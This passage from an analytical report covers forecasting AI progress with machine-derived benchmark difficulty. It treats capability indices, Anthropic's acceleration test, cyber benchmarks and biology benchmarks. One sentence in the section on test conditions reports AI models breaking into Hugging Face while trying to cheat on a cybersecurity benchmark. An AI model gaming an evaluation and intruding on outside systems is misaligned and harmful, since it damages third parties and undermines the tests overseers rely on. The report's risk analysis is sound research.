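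The statistic can also produce false alarms. If one model in a hundred underperformed selectively, and the statistic flagged 90% of those and about 10% of the rest, only about 8% of the flagged models would be underperforming selectively. Other causes can produce a suspicious pattern too, as with the model that failed every Web of Lies item with the answer "no", or a model that had memorized some hard questions. Testers who see unexpected failures on easy items should rerun those items with different prompts and leave the results out of the difficulty estimates until they know the cause.

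## Turning a difficulty estimate into a date

A difficulty estimate specifies how capable a model has to be to do a task. To predict when such a model will exist, a forecaster also needs to know how capable the best models are now and how fast they are improving. A capability index gives all three numbers on one scale, so the calculation is short.

### From capability to calendar

Ho and colleagues describe each benchmark by a curve with a difficulty and a slope. Solving the formula for that curve gives the capability at which a model should reach a score of p:

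capability needed = difficulty + ln(p / (1 − p)) / slope

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a score of 50% the last term is zero, so the capability needed equals the difficulty. For 90% the last term is about 2.2 divided by the slope. If the best models improve at a steady rate, the wait is

years to wait = (capability needed − capability now) / gain per year

Ho and colleagues estimated the yearly gain in capability using only models that set a new record at release. The record rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). GPT-5, the best model in their data, had a capability of 2.65.

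Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 3.2 and a slope of 2. GPT-5 should score about 25% on it. A score of 50% requires 0.55 more units of capability, which takes one year. A score of 90% requires a capability of 4.3 (3.2 + 2.2/2), which takes three years. The two ends of the confidence interval for the trend give a range of about 10 to 15 months for the 50% score and about 30 to 44 months for the 90% score.

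Changing only the slope leaves the date for 50% alone but moves the date for 90% by years:

| Slope | Expected score now | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 10% | 1 | 2 |

Models master the lowest-scoring of these three benchmarks first and the highest-scoring last, so a forecaster who ranked them by current scores would get the order backwards.

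These dates are for a model's release, and its developer will have the capability earlier. Claude Mythos Preview's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, dates the first internal use of an early version to February 24, six weeks before the April 7 announcement. The earlier date is the relevant one for risks that arise inside the developer's own systems.

### How errors in difficulty become errors in time

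The error in the date equals the error in difficulty divided by the gain per year. At a gain of 0.55 units a year, an error of 0.1 units moves the date by about two months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where the best models gain about 14 points a year, an error of one point moves the date by about 26 days.

An error in the difficulty estimate shifts the predicted date by the same amount however far away the target is, but an error in the trend shifts distant dates more. In the example above, uncertainty about the trend gives a window of 5 months around a date one year away and 14 months around a date three years away. The difficulty estimate is therefore the first thing to improve for benchmarks that models will soon master, while the trend matters more for distant ones.

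Difficulty estimates are worst for benchmarks on which every model scores close to zero. In the earlier example of a new 100-question benchmark, two models with capabilities of 2.2 and 2.5 scored 2% and 5%. Suppose the stronger one is the best model available. The next table shows how the forecast changes if the weaker model gets one more or one fewer question right.

| Weaker model's score | Estimated difficulty | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
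|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 2% | 3.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 3% | 4.2 | 3.0 | 5.3 |

One extra correct answer out of a hundred moves the forecast date for a 90% score from 3.0 to 5.3 years away. The error is this large because the extra answer raises the estimated difficulty and flattens the estimated slope, and both changes make the forecast date later. A forecaster in this position would do better to give a wide range, or to wait for a model that scores 10% or 20%.

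The dates will also tend to be too late, because the index probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues suggest using the trend mainly for benchmarks with few results, after checking that the benchmark does not depend on an unusual mix of abilities. If it does, they say extending the benchmark's own past scores may work better.

### How well the trend has held up

Ho and colleagues tested the trend on past data by extending the line as it stood at the start of September 2024. They chose that date as the worst case because it fell just before the release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Over the next year, the best models did slightly better than the line predicted. Reasoning models are the likely reason, since every model that set a new high after that date was one, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

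A small miss in a deliberately hard case is encouraging, but this is only one test over one year. It also covers only half of the calculation, because it compared predicted capability with later capability. Checking whether benchmarks reached particular scores on the predicted dates would also have tested the difficulties and slopes.

Results since then provide a second test. GPT-5 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, the trend predicts a best score of about 166 in November 2026, or 170 at the top of the confidence interval. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, so the forecast was about seven months behind. The test is rough because Epoch AI changed the benchmarks and the fitting method, and because a single record score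 may be partly luck, but the forecast missed in the same direction as in the first test.

The 0.55 figure may also be an average over two periods with different rates. When Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines and estimated the breakpoint from the data, the break came in April 2024. The best models gained 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. Kwa and colleagues had found a similar change in time horizons, whose doubling time seemed to fall from seven months to four in 2024. For the illustrative benchmark, the wait until 50% is 19 months at the older rate and 10 at the newer one. Using the newer rate would also have given a forecast ECI of about 170 for November 2026, closer to the actual result.

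Ho and colleagues tested how quickly a forecaster could detect such a break, using simulated data in which models began to improve twice as fast in 2027. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, their method detected the change within two to three months. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

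The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside other evidence, as a reason to look further. The historical break would not have triggered an alarm, because its ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of 2.

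### Forecasting from computing power

A trend over time can go wrong if whatever drives it changes. An alternative is to tie ability to one of the causes of progress, the amount of computing power that goes into training a model. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, do this with the two-parameter formula from item response theory. They found that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training:

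ability = a × log(training compute) + b

The predicted score on a benchmark is the average chance of passing across its questions, each with its own difficulty and slope. Earlier methods first predicted how well a model would predict text, then converted that into a benchmark score using separate constants for each pair of model and benchmark. The new method can use an ability estimated on one benchmark to predict the score on another that measures the same thing.

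Truong and colleagues used 6,612 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training) and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Once they knew the questions' difficulties, 50 questions per benchmark were enough to match or beat the usual methods. They needed fewer questions partly because they used the probability a model gives to the correct answer instead of a pass or a failure. In a simulation, this let them estimate difficulties reliably from as few as two models. But the simulated probabilities were typically within about one percentage point of the formula's predictions, and real models deviate much more, as their uneven strengths and weaknesses show.

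The method also extends to repeated attempts, with preliminary results from 12 models and 120 questions. If P is the chance of passing on one attempt, the chance of at least one pass in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − P)^k. Ten attempts can make a task almost three logits easier, so a forecast that allows only one attempt will give a date that is correspondingly too late.

Such a law is useful to forecasters because a developer's computing plans are sometimes known before the model exists. However, the constants a and b are specific to one family of models trained with the same methods. Developers keep improving their methods, so a law fitted to today's family will underestimate next year's models.

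Ho and colleagues estimate that, in three families of Llama models, multiplying training compute by ten raised capability by about 0.39 units on average. With unchanged methods, gaining the 0.55 units in the illustrative example would take about 26 times as much compute, or from 16 to 98 times depending on the family. They also estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about six per year, so a year later the same gain would take about four and a half times as much. The factor of six is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from no improvement to a factor of 50.

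The two approaches are therefore best used together. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would still add about 0.3 units a year if developers stopped increasing their computing power. At that rate, the illustrative benchmark would reach 50% in almost two years instead of one, a delay that a forecaster using only the trend over time would not predict.

### Comparison with human forecasters

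Human forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress, as Todd did for FrontierMath in August 2025. Ho and colleagues compared their trend only with later capability scores, not with people's forecasts of the same results.

FrontierMath allows a rough retrospective forecast. GPT-5 scored 25% on it in August 2025. The forecast assumes that the best models gain 13 ECI points a year from then. It uses a shallow slope of 0.08 from WeirdML and a steep one of 0.21 from ARC-AGI, because a forecaster at the time would have been unsure of FrontierMath's own slope.

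| Date | Formula with shallow slope | Formula with steep slope | Human forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 34% | 50% | 40% (median in Epoch AI's survey) | 40.7% |
| September 2026 | 51% | 87% | | 94% |
| End of 2026 | 59% | 94% | 32% (Todd) | |

Either slope would have given a much better forecast for 2026 than Todd's. Over the shorter period, the median respondent in Epoch AI's survey was almost exactly right. The formula could have matched that only with a lucky choice of slope. The comparison is biased in the formula's favor, because the growth rate and slopes come from analyses published after August 2025.

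The formula corrects one of Todd's mistakes, because on its S-shaped curve a small gain near zero counts as a large step. It doesn't resolve Todd's doubt about whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, because a forecaster still has to choose which past period to extrapolate from.

### Anthropic's test for faster progress

Anthropic uses its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI or AECI, to look for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold at AI systems that compress two years of AI progress into one. If the company's models are not improving faster than before, AI cannot be causing a large acceleration. Faster improvement could come from AI or something else, and Anthropic says it then has to investigate.

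The AECI draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic plots the scores of its own models that set a new company record, fits one straight line to the scores up to a chosen model and another to the scores from that model on, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models it chose as the breakpoint.

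The range is wide partly because the ratio depends on the length of the later segment. In Anthropic's figures, the old trend is a gain of 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above the trend line. If the later segment covers two months, the normal gain is 2.3 points and the actual gain is 8.1, so the ratio is about 3.6. If it covers six months, the same jump gives a ratio of about 1.9. A single model far above the line is not enough to tell whether progress has become faster or has taken one large step.

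Anthropic lists several reasons for caution. The line contains few models, and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. A different but equally reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower its score. To check whether every new model looks like a break when it is released, the company refitted the index at each past release date using only the data available then.

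Anthropic accepted that progress had sped up but gave four reasons for not crediting AI:

- People made the advances behind the gains, and interviews with them confirmed that the weaker models of the time had not helped much.
- The slope reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it says nothing about what that model can contribute.
- Technical staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also depends on computing power, so Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast.
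- When the company checked early reports that the model had made major research contributions, the contributions turned out to be smaller than they first seemed, or different in kind.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic concedes that they are also the evidence it can least substantiate publicly, because the details are sensitive. The point about timing is correct but does not show that earlier models did not contribute.

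The argument about productivity depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take about a fortyfold increase in productivity, roughly ten times the reported gain. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, that estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19, and the reported fourfold gain speeds up progress by only 30%. With an exponent of 0.5, the same gain would double the pace and meet the threshold. METR told Anthropic that it suspected the staff had overestimated their gains. If METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is less likely, though METR did not review how the company calculates the effect on overall progress.

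A one-time jump and a faster trend produce forecasts that diverge as more models come out, so results from later models could be used to tell them apart. A one-time jump of 5.8 points brings every future date forward by about five months. Doubling the slope halves the time left until each capability, so one that was four years away arrives in two.

Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, was about 1 point above the old trend line, well within the margin of error. This is weak evidence about how much Mythos Preview could help with research, because Opus 4.7 came so soon afterward and Anthropic presented it as less capable. It does suggest that the jump had not spread to all of Anthropic's models.

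| Model | Card published in 2026 | AECI, with 95% interval | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8), as restated in June | Above the old trend |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | Above it by a similar amount |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | Above it, a first for an Opus model since the jump |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) | Above it by a similar amount |

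In June, Anthropic argued that a self-reinforcing acceleration would have pushed Mythos 5 further from the trend line than Mythos Preview, and that this had not happened. METR also thought Mythos 5 was roughly on trend, although METR's tests were too easy to put an upper limit on what the model could do. In July, Anthropic called the evidence "not conclusive". By September, it thought the evidence pointed to a one-time event that had moved the whole line upward.

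The scores fit that reading, but a moderate acceleration over the summer could easily have gone unnoticed. In the September fit, Mythos 5.1 was 2.5 points above Mythos 5 after about three months, a rate of 10 points a year. The interval for Mythos 5.1 alone is almost 11 points wide, which is more than nine months of progress at the old pace. Anthropic based its conclusion more on its staff's daily experience that the models cannot replace senior researchers than on the scores. The September card also repeats a remark from the company's August risk report that it was "seeing early signs of potential acceleration".

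A general index can also understate a model that is good mainly at research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz discusses an internal model that was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, about a month of progress, but did much better on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understated this model because Anthropic had not given it a full range of general skills. If so, the AECI is least informative about the kind of model that would speed up AI research most. Mowshowitz's criticism grew sharper in November, when *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) disputed Anthropic's conclusion about automated research under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

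Claude Mythos 5.2, the subject of that article, may be a second jump. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, training a small language model as fast as possible. METR had already suspected that Anthropic might have trained the previous model for tasks of that kind.

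Epoch AI's public index (ECI) points the same way. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 in late October, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Some of that difference probably comes from Epoch AI's switch to the Bayesian version of the index, since GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 around the same time. Subtracting those 3 points leaves a gain of 5 between one release and the next, which would still be over four months of progress at the recent pace. Forecasters who treated the April jump as a one-time event should therefore also calculate their dates with a steeper trend until a few more models have come out.

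## Whether machine-derived difficulty predicted progress in cybersecurity

Hacking tests are the best-documented trial of machine-derived difficulty on risk-relevant tasks. Testers have scored successive models on them since early 2024, and forecasters can compare the scores with expert labels, human completion times and a capability index. Most of the tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Others are cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must take over from start to finish.

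### Tiers set by experts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its narrow cyber tasks into four tiers by the expertise a person would need: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. A data analyst who knows little about security would count as a technical non-expert, while expert tasks typically require deep knowledge of security.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts models' average success on apprentice tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. No model before April 2025 had solved any of the expert challenges. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Models therefore began to succeed on the two tiers in the order that experts would have predicted, but the tier labels did not indicate the timing. Success on the expert tier rose from zero to 73% in about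 a year, faster than success on the apprentice tier rose from 10% to 50%, though the comparison is rough because the 73% is a single record-setting model's result and the apprentice figures are averages.

The security company Irregular saw something similar with its private challenges, which it divides into easy, medium and hard. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that scores on the easy and medium tiers rose steadily over 18 months, while scores on the hard tier stayed near zero until mid-2025 and then reached roughly 60% by late autumn. In June 2025, extrapolating from the hard tier's scores alone would have predicted several more years of failure, or nothing definite.

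The S-shape of the score curve, which stays low for a while and then rises quickly, explains only part of this jump. If "near zero" means 2%, a rise to 60% is a gain of 4.3 logits in about half a year. On the public benchmark Cybench, the best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, a gain of 3.7 logits in almost two years. Either the hard tier has an unusually steep slope or something besides the models changed. Irregular credits a mixture of better reasoning, training data and scaffolding, and its chart combines results from different scaffolds.

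On a newer set of challenges, the experts' tiers did not even give the right order. FrontierCyber asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates for two successive OpenAI models:

| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard tiers, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Only the elite tier's label clearly matched the results. Current scores would also have predicted progress poorly. The next model after GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.3 logits on the easy tier and only about 1 on each of the medium and hard tiers, although GPT-5.6 Sol's nearly equal scores suggested that models would master all three together.

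Test builders can also misjudge how long their tests will remain difficult. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a cyber range with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

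The range may have been somewhat easier than its builders intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start, that no security team was watching, and that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. Still, item response theory would not have done better here, because GPT-5.6 Sol's failures set only a lower limit on the range's difficulty. Passes and failures also can't separate the two models that solved it, but cost can, since the median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

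### From six minutes to three hours

Human working time gives a finer scale than four tiers. In July 2025 the software engineer Sean Peters applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five cyber benchmarks. He found that the best models had a 50% time horizon of 6 minutes, and that the horizon was doubling about every five months. In 2026 Lyptus Research, a group that grew out of Peters's project, estimated a horizon of roughly 3 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The figures appear in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

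The 3-hour horizon is thirty times the 6-minute one, and most of that difference probably comes from the change in method rather than progress. The best models in the two studies are about nine months apart. Lyptus Research estimated that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, they would triple in nine months, leaving a factor of ten for the change in method. If the whole difference were progress, horizons would have doubled about every 1.8 months, a rate neither study found.

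| | Peters, July 2025 | Lyptus Research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best 50% horizon | 6 minutes | About 3 hours |
| Recent doubling time | About 5 months | 5.7 months |
| Human times | Competition records for 40 tasks, estimates for the rest | Study involved ten security professionals |
| Limit per attempt | 15 or 25 tool calls on hacking challenges | 2 million tokens |

Peters's competition records were first-solve times, the same fast times that *BRIDGE* used for Cybench. Peters estimated most of the other times with help from an AI model. Each tested model got one attempt per task and a small number of actions. The small model o4-mini slightly outperformed o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Peters attributed to chance. For the follow-up, Peters planned to pay a professional for time estimates, run each model three to five times, and add benchmarks built from real software flaws.

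The two studies agree well on the doubling time, as one would expect if the errors in human times were similar for short and long tasks, so a forecaster could have used either to predict growth. But a forecaster who used the 6-minute figure would have predicted that models would manage a three-hour task in mid-2027, about two years after the study's models, while a better measurement gave early 2026.

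### How the token budget changes the answer

Lyptus Research also varied how much text a model could read and write during an attempt. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. The larger limit increased the same model's horizon by as much as ten months of progress would at a doubling time of 5.7 months.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an even larger effect at an 80% success rate, with the best models' horizon rising from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. In an experiment described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, at an average cost of only around $10 a run.

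A low token budget distorts the estimates most for long tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed for a task with the time the task takes people. Tasks that take people ten times as long needed about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. With a fixed budget, models therefore run out of tokens on the longest tasks first, and these failures look the same as failures from lack of ability. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that takes a human expert roughly 20 hours.

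Machine-derived difficulty estimates also depend on the token budget. If the response matrix comes from runs limited to 2.5 million tokens, long tasks will look too hard relative to short ones, and the predicted dates for solving them will be too late. Even a generous budget may not remove this bias. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two cyber ranges and found that performance rose with the logarithm of computing power without leveling off.

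The token budget also affects the growth rate, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months. Peters and Lyptus Research both used fairly tight limits, so their close agreement on doubling times is less reassuring than it seems.

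### Two trends that new models broke

AISI's estimates come closer to a forecasting test, because the institute made them before the models that outpaced them appeared. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber time horizons doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With this revision, the forecast time to go from a one-hour horizon to an eight-hour one falls from 24 months to 14.

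Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI had checked that the February estimate did not depend on any single model, and leaving one out gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That check could detect only errors in fitting past data, so it could not show whether a new model would depart from the trend.

It is hard to tell from AISI's tasks how far the two models exceeded the trend. Only six tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview passed all six every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit, and GPT-5.5 passed five every time. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and had few timings for the six longest. A slightly different choice of long tasks could have raised or lowered the horizons. AISI says its curve is not a prediction, and that it could not tell whether the two models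 marked a faster trend or an isolated break.

### The Cyber ECI

A capability index doesn't need human completion times, so it avoids some of these problems. To build a cyber version of the ECI, Epoch AI adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the general collection and refits all the models and benchmarks together using the older least-squares method. It then re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone, as it does for mathematics and software. To measure uncertainty, it repeats this 2,000 times with randomly resampled data and reports the range containing the middle 90% of the results.

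Epoch AI first applied a version of this method in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), using about fifteen cyber benchmarks, some of them in several parts. It entered AISI's four tiers as four separate benchmarks, so the models' scores, instead of the tiers' labels, determined how far apart the tiers were.

Epoch AI also had to allow for tasks that nobody could complete. One benchmark, ExploitGym, contains 898 real software flaws, and its makers estimate that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack needed to pass. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as the maximum score. The 42.4% that OpenAI later reported for GPT-6 Astra is 65% of that maximum, so it would count as 65%, almost one logit higher. Epoch AI says its results would be much the same with any maximum of 50% or more.

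The June analysis compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. The last column converts months to ECI points using the general index's pace of 14 points a year, which is only approximately right for the cyber version.

| Model | Months ahead of trend (90% interval) | Approximate ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 (3 to 13) | 8 (4 to 15) |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 (1 to 5) | 4 (1 to 6) |

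These figures helped settle an argument about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. On AISI's expert tier, the blog monkfrom.earth lists 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5, with margins of error of about 8 points each. But there were two versions of Mythos Preview, and many early comparisons used the weaker one. Several benchmarks were also close to saturation. Mythos Preview's lead came largely from benchmarks that were still hard, including ExploitGym and AISI's ranges.

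Benchmarks keep saturating. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning in Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to stay hard for years were saturating in months. ExploitBench, which consists of flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, was one of the hard benchmarks in Epoch AI's June analysis. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it.

### What a forecast in early 2026 would have said

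A forecaster who extended the Cyber ECI trend in January 2026 would have expected the best models to reach Mythos Preview's level in about November, with a range from July 2026 to May 2027. Anthropic announced the model in April, which would have left the forecaster three months to prepare instead of the expected ten.

An error of seven months could put a forecaster a whole risk level behind. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as "High" in cyber capability in February 2026 and the first that it rated "Critical", the top level of its risk scale, in September.

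This error is small, though, compared with the errors of people who expected Irregular's hard tier or AISI's newest range to last. The general index's trend was off by about as much, in the same direction, over the fifteen months to November 2026. Extending the trend seems to give a date that is too late by months rather than years, at least when forecasting this far ahead.

The reconstruction makes the method look better than a real forecast would have. Epoch AI built the index after Mythos Preview's release and used the model's scores partly to determine how hard the benchmarks were. It added ExploitGym and ExploitBench only after the older tests had stopped distinguishing between the best models. A forecaster in January, relying on Cybench and other nearly saturated tests, would have struggled even to describe the level that Mythos Preview was about to reach.

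Results since June suggest that Mythos Preview was not an outlier. CyScenarioBench, another benchmark from Irregular, tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, and Epoch AI confirmed that scores from different developers are comparable. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Mythos 5 scored 36.7% in June. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 27%, but GPT-6 Astra scored 59% in September. If the old trend had held, the best models would not have matched Mythos Preview until November.

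These scores fit either a one-time jump followed by progress at the old pace or a steeper trend. Anthropic's slope ratio didn't distinguish between these possibilities for the company's general index either. Like the mathematics and software versions, the Cyber ECI can't show whether its field is improving faster than others.

### Building exploits and finding flaws

An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then build an exploit, a way of using the weakness to do something unauthorized. The Cyber ECI mostly measures skill at building exploits. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code.

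A model's skill at finding undiscovered flaws in real programs is hard to test with a response matrix, which needs tasks with known answers. Nobody has a complete list of these flaws, so when a model finds nothing, the program may have none left or the model may have missed them.

Epoch AI looked instead at how many flaws organizations disclosed. Among 21 notable organizations, disclosures of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. They kept climbing, and Epoch AI later counted around 2,500 in July, about five times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview.

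Counts like these depend on both ability and effort, just as a raw pass rate depends on both how easy the task is and how strong the models are. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, so the partners probably searched far more than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked code library, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no sign that it searched better than the AI tools they already used. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

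A forecaster who treated the Cyber ECI as a measure of hacking in general could therefore have dated one skill about right and the other too late. FrontierCyber has since narrowed this gap by directly scoring the discovery of unknown flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on its easy tier, up from its predecessor's 14%, which suggests that this skill was still improving quickly in September, regardless of how much Mythos Preview had added in April.

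Even for exploits, difficulty estimated from old flaws may not carry over to new ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version that used only flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder. The model may also have learned some of the answers for the older flaws in training, because information about them has been public for longer.

### From test scores to harm

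None of these forecasts predicts how much damage attackers will do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to fill that gap with models of nine kinds of attack, each of which multiplies four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for a world with little or no AI use. For one of the nine scenarios, nine security experts then judged how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could do particular tasks from Cybench and BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. The experts gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. To cover all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models as experts, and one human expert checked the models' estimates for implausible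 values. They then drew thousands of random values from the estimated ranges to get a distribution of total harm.

The AI systems of the time raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. An AI that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks would raise it significantly further. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. Because the factors multiply, the harm would be about five times as large if AI raised each one by half.

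Errors in the estimates multiply in the same way. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, which can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, and so did the gap between them and the language models, which tended to predict less harm. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the most capable AI systems, which matter most to a forecaster. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

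Machine-derived difficulty could improve one part of this method. Cybench was nearly saturated by April 2026, so a risk model tied to its score can hardly reflect later progress, but one tied to the Cyber ECI could. Someone would still have to judge what a given ECI means for the number of attackers or the damage they do, because pass and fail results don't contain that information.

Test conditions can also make models look more or less dangerous than they are. AISI's published ranges have had no active defenders, which makes them easier than a well-guarded company. OpenAI reported in late July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The break-in may have depended on the unreleased model, or Hugging Face may have been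 an easier target than Zero Energy.

Harm also depends on who can use the models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an experiment in which novices struggled with hard hacking challenges even when they had eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025. People without any security training can now solve all of those challenges with AI agents. RAND also points out that tests of attack skills don't measure how much the same models help defenders.

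Attackers who want to avoid a developer's safeguards may prefer models they can download and run themselves. Lyptus Research found that such models were about 5.7 months behind the leading ones in cyber time horizons, and AISI found that the downloadable GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. A forecaster predicting when these attackers will gain a capability would therefore add four to six months to the date for the leading models. That delay is almost as long as the seven months by which the trend missed Mythos Preview.

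## Whether machine-derived difficulty predicts progress in biology

Cybersecurity tests are fairly close to real attacks because both take place on computers, but biology tests are further from the harm they stand in for. In biology tests, models answer written questions or work through tasks on a computer, while anyone trying to make a biological weapon would also have to succeed in a laboratory. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether machine-derived difficulty predicts which biology tests models will pass next, and whether passing them has much to do with laboratory work.

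### Where the recent gains fall

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026), Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND applied item response theory to biology benchmarks to find out what AI can do now that it could not do before. They found that many of the tasks no longer provide useful information, although a group of harder tasks still distinguishes between models. Recent gains were mainly on difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks".

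*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025) had already reported signs of saturation in MMLU-Bio, WMDP-Bio and PubMedQA. That saturation alone would have made progress appear to slow for a forecaster who averaged old and new benchmarks.

It is not surprising that the gains fell on difficult tasks. Suppose the best model's ability rises from 2 to 3 logits. Under the Rasch formula, its chances change as follows:

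| Difficulty of the task | Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| 2.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 |
| 6 | 2% | 5% | 3 |

The model improved by one logit on all three tasks, but the gain is easy to see only on the task whose difficulty is close to the model's ability. Any field with saturated easy tasks would show the same pattern, including fields that pose no danger.

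The RAND finding is worrying because of the claim that the difficult tasks are also the ones relevant to risk. Passes and failures can't establish that. Ellison and colleagues used what they call an interpretive taxonomy alongside those results, and classifying tasks by what they mean for risk takes human judgment.

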